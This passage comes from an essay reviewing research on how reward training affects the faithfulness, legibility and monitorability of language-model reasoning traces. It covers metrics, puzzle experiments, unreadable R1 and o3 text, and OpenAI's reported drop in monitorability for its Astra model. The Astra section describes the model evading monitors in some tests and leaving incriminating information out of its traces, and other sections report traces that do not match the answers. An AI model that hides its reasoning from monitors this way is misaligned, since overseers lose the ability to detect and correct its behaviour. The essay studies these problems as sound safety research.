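Here *v* is the verifier's answer, and the score is 1 if its two answers match and 0 if they differ. For the pens, the verifier can work out 12 with or without the question, so SR is 1. For the suspects, it answers "Ben" with the question and finds no answer without it, so SR is 0. A person checking the model would normally have the question too, and could follow this trace. SR therefore tests whether a trace is enough without the question, which is stricter than most readers need. But a trace can still pass with steps missing or wrong.

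CIR can also be low even when the answer depends on the trace. If the model reaches its answer in the first tenth of a trace and spends the rest checking it, the same probabilities give a CIR of only about 0.05, even though that first tenth was essential. This matters most for long traces with a lot of checking.

### What happened on 40 kinds of puzzle

Yu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzle generators with automatic scoring. The tasks included small sudokus, geometry problems and matrix operations. The model could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and the GRPO reward depended only on the answer.

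CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17, often while accuracy improved. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Scores that started low tended to stay low.

The low-scoring traces are often fluent but contain no reasoning. For a sudoku, the trained model wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers by making sure each row, column and block contained every digit, then gave its answer without deducing anything. A Llama model trained on another number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here" as its trace, a placeholder copied from its instructions.

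This is probably because the models could solve many of these tasks without reasoning in text. To test this, the researchers trained a second set of models to answer directly. On tasks where both metrics ended below 0.15, the models that wrote traces were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than those that didn't. On tasks where either metric ended high, the models that wrote traces were 18 points more accurate.

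SR and CIR both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR fell on most tasks with smaller gains. Changes in accuracy correlated with changes in SR (rank correlation 0.57), but their correlation with changes in CIR was weak and could have been due to chance (0.17).

Results were better on the hardest level of a competition mathematics benchmark, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. An outcome reward can therefore improve a trace when the model needs the trace to find the answer. Model size also seems to matter. A model half the size ended with low scores on most tasks, while SR generally rose for a model more than twice the size.

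Higher-scoring traces can still contain incorrect reasoning, as the paper's example from the mathematics benchmark shows. The problem asks for the area of a region that is a tilted square with an area of 4.5. The trained model's trace instead describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area. The answer earns the full reward, and a verifier that follows the final calculation will also reach it, but the trace would badly mislead someone trying to learn the geometry.

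### Teaching good traces or rewarding them

Yu and colleagues then took eight tasks on which both metrics had been close to zero. A stronger model, o3-mini, wrote step-by-step solutions as if teaching a student. Before reward training, the small model learned to imitate the traces in these solutions, but not the answers. The table gives approximate values at the end of reward training.

| Example traces per task | CIR | SR |
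|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even two or eight examples made a large difference. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets. So the more informative traces came with better answers here, whereas Kirchner and colleagues found that training for legibility lowered accuracy.

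One trace from the version with 64 examples shows the matrix after each operation. The last operation leaves "5 8" in the top row, but the final matrix on the next line has "5 5" there. A reader can see exactly where the mistake occurred, which would be impossible with a vague plan.

The researchers also tried adding either metric to the outcome reward:

$$r = r_{\mathrm{outcome}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{SR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = r_{\mathrm{outcome}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CIR}$$

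To save computation, the researchers calculated CIR from ten cuts instead of a cut at every token. With α or β set to 1, the rewarded metric rose, the other usually rose with it, and final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary reward training. The model could have raised SR just by repeating the question in its trace, so they also used a stricter version of SR that deletes paraphrases of the question, and that score improved too.

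The published samples are less encouraging than the scores. After training with the SR reward, the sudoku trace is still a restatement of the rules. In a binary arithmetic task, the trace calculates one number and then gives a different one as the answer. After training with the CIR reward, a trace about swapping digits in a binary string lists two long rows of apparently arbitrary numbers and ends with 557 as the answer. Such a trace could still have a high CIR, because the reward is for the answer depending on the text, whether or not the text makes sense.

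GPT-4o-mini judged whether traces contained concrete steps, explicit calculations and a rich vocabulary. Supervised training made all three more common than in the initial model. The metric rewards made concrete steps and calculations more common still, but made rich vocabulary less common than it was after supervised training. Part of that difference may be style borrowed from o3-mini. I wouldn't count plainer wording as a loss in a sudoku solution, since it might be easier to check, but no people rated these traces.

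### What cutting a trace can show

Cutting a trace short can change a model's answer by removing information the model needed, but also by giving it unfamiliar input. The model has learned to answer after complete traces, not ones that stop in the middle of a sentence.

This problem mostly makes traces seem more important than they are, so low CIR scores are more reliable than high ones. If the model gives the same answer wherever the trace stops, the answer evidently doesn't depend on the rest. A high score is harder to interpret, especially after training with the CIR reward, because a model could raise its score by getting worse at answering from an unfinished trace.

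Deleting text can also make a trace seem less important than it is. If a trace states a subtotal twice, deleting one copy may not change the answer, even though deleting both would. A model may also reach the same answer another way when part of its trace is missing. An unchanged answer shows that the model could reach it without the deleted text, but the model may still have used that text when it was there.

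Controls can reduce the problem of unfamiliar input. For example, Tang and colleagues replaced LREM's keywords with random tokens or a repeated query. Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by training a second model to answer without a trace, so the missing trace was not unfamiliar to it. However, this only tests whether the task requires a trace. The original model might still rely on its trace even if another model can learn to answer without one.

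### When the trace and the answer disagree

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five open vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Other groups had trained all five with reinforcement learning, starting from the same Qwen model.

The first test replaced each trace with a short filler that ends "This should be the final answer." This made little difference to accuracy across five sets of questions, changing it by less than 1.6 percentage points in 21 of 25 comparisons. The largest drop was 2.25 points. On questions that required several steps, two of the models improved by more than five points.

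The models became less certain of their answers, even when accuracy improved. CIR would reflect this change because it uses probabilities, but accuracy doesn't measure it. The models may have lost certainty because the trace had given them useful support, or because the filler was unfamiliar.

Zhao and colleagues also planted false information, either in a caption before the question or at the start of the model's own trace. Both lowered accuracy substantially. As a control, they used the caption "This is an image", which had almost no effect. Captions and trace openings that supported the correct answer raised accuracy. So the models were responding to the content of the text, and unfamiliar input can't be the whole explanation.

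They then measured whether the conclusion of each trace matched the answer. They call this faithfulness, but point out that it is weaker than the usual meaning, because a trace can match the answer without having influenced it. A mismatch is more informative, because the stated reasoning then can't explain the answer. In one example, the trace counts the curtains in a room and concludes that there is one, but the model selects "2", which is correct.

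A language model judged most of these cases, but people checked a sample. Eight annotators read 600 outputs, three per output, and their majority verdict matched the model's in 91.8% of cases. The model was slightly stricter, judging 65.3% of the outputs consistent, compared with 70.8% for the annotators. People can therefore spot a mismatch reliably, though the annotators weren't asked whether the traces helped them understand the answers.

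Zhao and colleagues ran GRPO on questions about counting and spatial relations, rewarding correct answers and the required format, with no KL penalty. During training, accuracy rose while consistency between trace and answer generally fell, even on ordinary questions with nothing planted. The paper plots these changes without giving exact figures, and results varied so much between random seeds that the size of the effect is uncertain.

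Among the five existing models, those that best resisted the planted openings also had the most mismatches between trace and answer. They often selected the correct answer after a trace that supported the wrong one. This is good for accuracy, but anyone monitoring the trace would expect the wrong answer.

Rewarding a correct answer only when the trace agreed with it kept the two consistent. But combining this reward with training on planted text made training unstable, and the model learned to copy whatever text it was given. In one example, a false caption for a photo of food said that celery sticks lay between the hummus and the chocolates. The model repeated this in its trace and answered "celery sticks", so the trace agreed with the answer even though none of it came from the image. A version trained on planted text without the consistency reward wrote its own description of the photo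 and correctly answered "carrot sticks".

### How much of a long trace is needed

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, some of which may be unnecessary. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed the beginning, middle or end of a 32-billion-parameter model's traces on 100 graduate-level science questions. The model then wrote its answer from what was left. Removing the middle changed the text of the answers least.

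In a larger test, two models finished their traces, and up to 75% of each trace was then deleted from the middle before the models answered. The deletion did not change either model's average score on three benchmarks, which was 65.8% for one and 74.2% for the other.

The models had already written the other three quarters of the reasoning by then, so it was not necessarily wasted. The end of a trace often states the conclusion, so a model can copy the answer from there even if it needed the middle to work it out. When three language models labelled the function of individual steps in two datasets, conclusions made up about 30% of the final steps but only 1–2% of those in the middle.

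Hwang and colleagues ran a different test that kept the reasoning the same length. They replaced part of each trace with text from a model not trained on reasoning traces, then measured how predictable the original answer was. The answer's perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, was 1.54 with the original trace, 1.52 with a new middle, 1.56 with a new beginning, and 1.58 with a new end. The order fits their argument, but the differences amount to only about one or two percentage points in the typical probability of each token.

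They also found that models pay little attention to the middle of a trace when writing the answer. This is weak evidence that the middle is redundant, because, as they acknowledge, models tend to neglect the middle of long texts even when it contains something important.

Removing the middle also worked for training. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on example traces with about 20% of the tokens cut averaged 75.2% on three benchmarks, compared with 73.5% for one trained on the complete traces. Nearly all of that gain came from AIME 2024, a contest with only 30 problems. The model attempted each problem three times and gave four more correct answers out of 90. Two smaller Qwen models also did slightly better with the shortened traces. With GRPO, excluding the middle fifth of the trace from the updates raised average accuracy from 51.2% to 52.4% for one model and from 25.8% to 34.5%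 for another.

We can't tell from these results whether the shorter traces explain as much. When another language model condensed the traces with instructions to keep all the essential steps, accuracy after training fell to 60.1%. A person might well have preferred those condensed traces, as people in the study by Bhambri and colleagues preferred traces that were worse for training.

Whether a shorter trace still explains as much depends on what is missing. A reader loses little if the missing text only repeats an earlier check. If the failed attempts are missing, the final argument may still be complete, but someone monitoring the model no longer knows what else it tried. If the deductions are missing, the reader cannot see how the conclusion follows from the problem.

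The middle contains all of these. In the two datasets, 54% and 39% of its steps were deductions, and about 14% were backtracking. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many of the deductions belonged to attempts the model later abandoned, but they don't claim that any particular step was redundant. A capable model or an expert may be able to fill in what is missing, but their reconstruction can't establish that the original model took the same route.

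The shrinking traces in DeepRetrieval may have lost only filler, or they may have lost the reasons for a query. We can't tell which from accuracy and recall. A better test would give people either the full trace or the shortened one and ask what the answer would be if one number in the question changed. Readers could work this out if they had followed the reasoning, but would have to solve the problem themselves if they had only found the conclusion.

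## Released reasoning models: unreadable passages and whether they matter

The controlled experiments on reward training mostly used small models. Developers have also released much larger reasoning models, whose traces sometimes contain passages that people cannot understand. Researchers disagree about how common these passages are, what causes them and whether the models use them.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

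The best-documented early case is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training it with GRPO and no example traces to imitate. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers sampled several answers and took the most common one. Its traces grew steadily longer and included more checking and more alternative approaches. When the researchers doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens late in training, both trace length and accuracy jumped.

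The traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which DeepSeek attributes to the base model's training in several languages. The KL penalty did little to prevent this. Its weight was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps.

For the next model, R1, they first collected thousands of example traces in a conversational style. They then added a language-consistency reward to the reinforcement learning:

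$$R_{\mathrm{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

DeepSeek rewarded traces for the proportion of their words that were English, so a trace with 900 English words out of 1,000 would get 0.9. The reward made traces more readable, but when DeepSeek compared training with and without it, it found a "slight degradation" in performance. Sullivan and Koller's theorem on drift and reward would suggest such a drop, though it doesn't predict the size. The reward also doesn't check whether the words make sense together, so a trace of unrelated English words would get full marks.

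### Jose's test of 14 models

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) gave 14 models the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, without the multiple-choice options. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, two from Alibaba's Qwen family (QwQ and Qwen3 235B) and six of Anthropic's Claude models. The other four included DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1, and two models trained to imitate R1.

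GPT-4o graded the traces for illegibility, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read. One of R1's traces, about a chemical reaction, opens in plain English, and that passage scores 1. A later passage scores 5 because "benzyne" has become "benz Sibelius" but the argument is still visible. In passages that score 7 or 8, most of the words are unrelated to chemistry or to each other, though the answer still appears among them. Jose considers text above 5 difficult to monitor.

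All the reasoning models except Claude sometimes wrote unreadable passages. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78. Jose attributes these passages to reinforcement learning, mainly because DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote them. They were more common late in a trace and on harder questions.

The final answers, by contrast, were always readable. Jose therefore doubts that the models had lost the ability to stay coherent over a long text, since the incoherence would presumably have continued into the answers. In R1's case, training could have widened this difference in readability, because DeepSeek's reward for helpfulness scored only the final summary.

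The results on model size are less clear. Jose writes in his paper's abstract that larger models are less legible than smaller ones with the same kind of training, but in his online summary he describes size as mostly uncorrelated with illegibility.

### How unreadable text can be necessary but no better

To test whether QwQ uses its unreadable text, Jose split its traces into chunks of about 5,000 characters. He cut each trace where the chunks began to score 6 or more, closed the reasoning section and made the model answer immediately.

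The abstract reports that accuracy fell by 53%, while the online summary reports a 36% increase in incorrect answers. The two figures are compatible if both are relative changes and partly correct answers count as incorrect. For example, if accuracy fell from 40.4% to 19.0%, incorrect answers would rise from 59.6% to 81.0%, a relative increase of 36%.

Jose also sampled 100 traces for each question and compared their legibility with whether the answer was correct. The average correlation was 0.061, close to zero. Less legible traces were more likely to end in a correct answer on some questions and less likely on others.

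Both results can be true because the first experiment removes part of the reasoning, while the second compares complete traces. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and QwQ writes the last five clearly in half of its samples and mixes them with stray words in the other half. If it succeeds 40% of the time either way, legibility doesn't correlate with success. But if Jose cuts the messy traces after step five, the model has completed only half the steps, and its accuracy drops.

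A commenter on Jose's summary pointed out that the cut also removes any readable steps that come later, so the drop doesn't show that the model used the strange words. Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results. Smaller chunks locate the start of the unreadable text more precisely, but the cut still removes everything after it.

He also replied that capable models struggle to pick out the useful words. When he asked a Claude model to explain one of the unreadable passages, it reported only that it was confused. If a monitor has the same difficulty, it will miss useful steps inside a messy passage even if the text around them has no function.

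A cut trace is also unfamiliar input to the model, and the CIR metric has the same problem. One proposed solution is to train a model on its own traces with the nonsense deleted and see whether its performance drops. A commenter was 90% confident that it would drop by at most 3%. Jose expected a larger drop for traces as strange as those of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, but neither had run the test.

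### The R1 result on another host

Jose accessed R1 through an outside company that hosted the model. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist suspected that this company had set it up incorrectly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist ran the same code with a different host:

| R1 on GPQA Diamond | Jose's host | Other host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers (%) | 36.6 | 40.5 |
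| Partly correct (%) | 23.1 | 30.8 |
| Incorrect (%) | 40.3 | 28.8 |

No trace from the second host scored above 5. In Jose's data, about a fifth of the traces scored 7 or more by nostalgebraist's count, although the paper gives 29.4%. On the questions with the least readable original traces, 78% of the answers from Jose's host were wrong, compared with 48% from the second host. Jose's host was therefore probably running a damaged copy of R1.

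Jose found this convincing and replied that his paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. Others had also told him that the grader gave high scores to some text that was readable but hard to follow. He thinks the Qwen results, which include both QwQ experiments, depend less on the host, but he isn't confident.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes similar trouble reproducing unreadable text in open models. It reports that illegibility scores differed between grader models, and that graders seemed to penalise even Chinese words that made sense. The author also gave QwQ its own complete traces and sampled several answers from each. Less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after accounting for length.

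So most of the unreadable R1 text in Jose's study probably came from how the host ran the model. DeepSeek itself observed R1-Zero mixing languages, so that finding doesn't depend on Jose's study.

### Private shorthand

One explanation for unreadable text is that the model has developed a shorthand that helps it reason. Jose's cut traces are weak evidence for this. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) provides better evidence. It reports that some words changed meaning during o3's reward training, before any safety training, and that spotting them took extensive manual review.

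That resembles the semantic drift in the translation game. It is a serious problem for anyone reading the traces, because a familiar word with a new meaning is easier to miss than gibberish. However, a change of meaning during training doesn't show that the new meaning improved the model's answers. Jose would expect less legible traces to succeed more often if unreadable text were a more powerful way to reason, but QwQ's less legible traces did not succeed more often.

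### By-products that nothing corrects

An outcome reward can also reinforce useless text, because it credits every token of a successful output. For example, the small models in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* learned to write junk around correct calculations.

Some of o3's text looks like a by-product rather than a way to save space, because it repeats the same odd words many times in a row. These words appear often in o3's traces. One commenter discussing the traces cites a finding that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text.

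The outcome reward may not have caused all of the degraded text. Schoen, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, has seen o3's traces from several stages of training. He thinks the most likely cause is a later stage of supervised safety training, according to a comment on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*. The earlier traces had much less of the extreme repetition, but they already had the shifts in meaning. If he is right, two kinds of training damaged the model's text in different ways.

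### Ordinary compression

Another possibility is that models write the way people write hurried notes. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn makes this case in *The unintelligibility is ours*, using DeepSeek V3.2 on puzzles about the order of events. DeepSeek trained this model with a penalty for long traces and a reward for staying in one language.

As a trace goes on, V3.2 drops verbs and spaces and shortens names. This shorthand often saves no tokens. "Dog" is one token for this model, while the abbreviation "Dg" is two, and one passage took 92 tokens in shorthand but 89 after 1a3orn restored the full words. This suggests the model is imitating human notes, which people abbreviate to save keystrokes, rather than using an efficient language it invented.

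The occasional Chinese words also point to imitation. One phrase uses 到 where it should use 道. Both are pronounced *dào*, so someone typing Chinese phonetically could easily pick the wrong one. The model doesn't choose characters this way, so it presumably learned the error from text that people typed.

This is good evidence about V3.2's shorthand, but 1a3orn agrees that it doesn't explain o3's odd vocabulary. Text with human origins may also be unreadable to other people. A commenter in the same discussion compares traces from before safety training to personal notes on a phone, which only their writer can follow.

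The explanations are compatible. A single trace could contain ordinary human-style abbreviations, a few words with new meanings and some junk text.

### Whether readable traces had help

Claude's readable traces suggest that large-scale reward training can leave ordinary English intact. Schoen objects that the traces may be readable because Anthropic's training also acted on them. In the discussion under 1a3orn's post, nostalgebraist says that Anthropic has acknowledged rewarding traces directly until recently. By this account, Anthropic stopped with Claude 4.5, but the newer models still began by imitating older models' traces. In some training episodes, traces also accidentally reached the program that assigns rewards.

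This considerably weakens the evidence from Claude, because we can learn little about the effect of outcome rewards alone from a model that has learned to write pleasant, readable reasoning. Readable text could also be less honest, because rewarding a trace's appearance can teach a model to leave out what would look bad.

In reply, nostalgebraist argues that no released model could count against Schoen's view if unreadable traces show what reward training does by default and readable ones show that the developer must have intervened. Models from Google, xAI and several Chinese developers all write more ordinary English than o3, and nostalgebraist finds it unlikely that all of those developers prevented drift while OpenAI did not. Schoen answers that nobody outside these companies knows what training they applied to the traces, so the traces' readability is not evidence either way.

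Schoen is right that these models can't show what happens without intervention. The same is true of o3, because its released version had supervised training on its traces, which Schoen says made the traces worse.

### What developers reported in 2026

Odd language continued after o3. According to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, as quoted in comments on 1a3orn's post, 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. That is about 34 times GPT-5's rate, but still only 11 tokens in a trace of 2,000. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, and they appeared more often when the model was stuck in a loop.

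By September 2026, OpenAI's main concern was what its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, left out of its traces. The *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports lower monitorability than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra's behaviour is harder to detect by reading its traces. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its traces and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports that the decline holds across most output lengths.

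In some tests, Astra avoided detection by OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring, and reports that, overall, Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and infers from this that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

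In Emmons and colleagues' terms, the problems OpenAI describes are closer to a loss of coverage than a loss of legibility. Oddly worded traces can also be informative. The comment that reports Schoen's view of o3 cites a comparison in which o3, despite its strange wording, was more monitorable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose traces are readable.

### Why released models can't isolate one objective

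Two released models usually differ in many ways. Astra's reported changes include its pre-training data and the grading in its reinforcement learning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) adds that Astra uses looped Transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation without writing more text. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried mainly about the precedent, and did not claim that the architecture had necessarily made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. Outsiders can't tell how much of the decline came from the architecture, the data or the rewards.

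Models in the same family aren't independent evidence either. Developers often train a new model on an older one's traces, so the new model can inherit a habit even if its own rewards didn't encourage it. 1a3orn suspects this is why OpenAI's GPT-5 models share some of o3's vocabulary.

DeepSeek describes its training in unusual detail, but comparing R1-Zero with R1 doesn't isolate the effect of any single reward. Between the two models, the company added example traces, the language-consistency reward, general training data, and rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness reward scored the whole response, including the trace. DeepSeek also trained with and without the language reward, which comes closer to isolating that reward's effect. Most developers disclose little about their training data and rewards, so outsiders can't run a similar comparison on their models.
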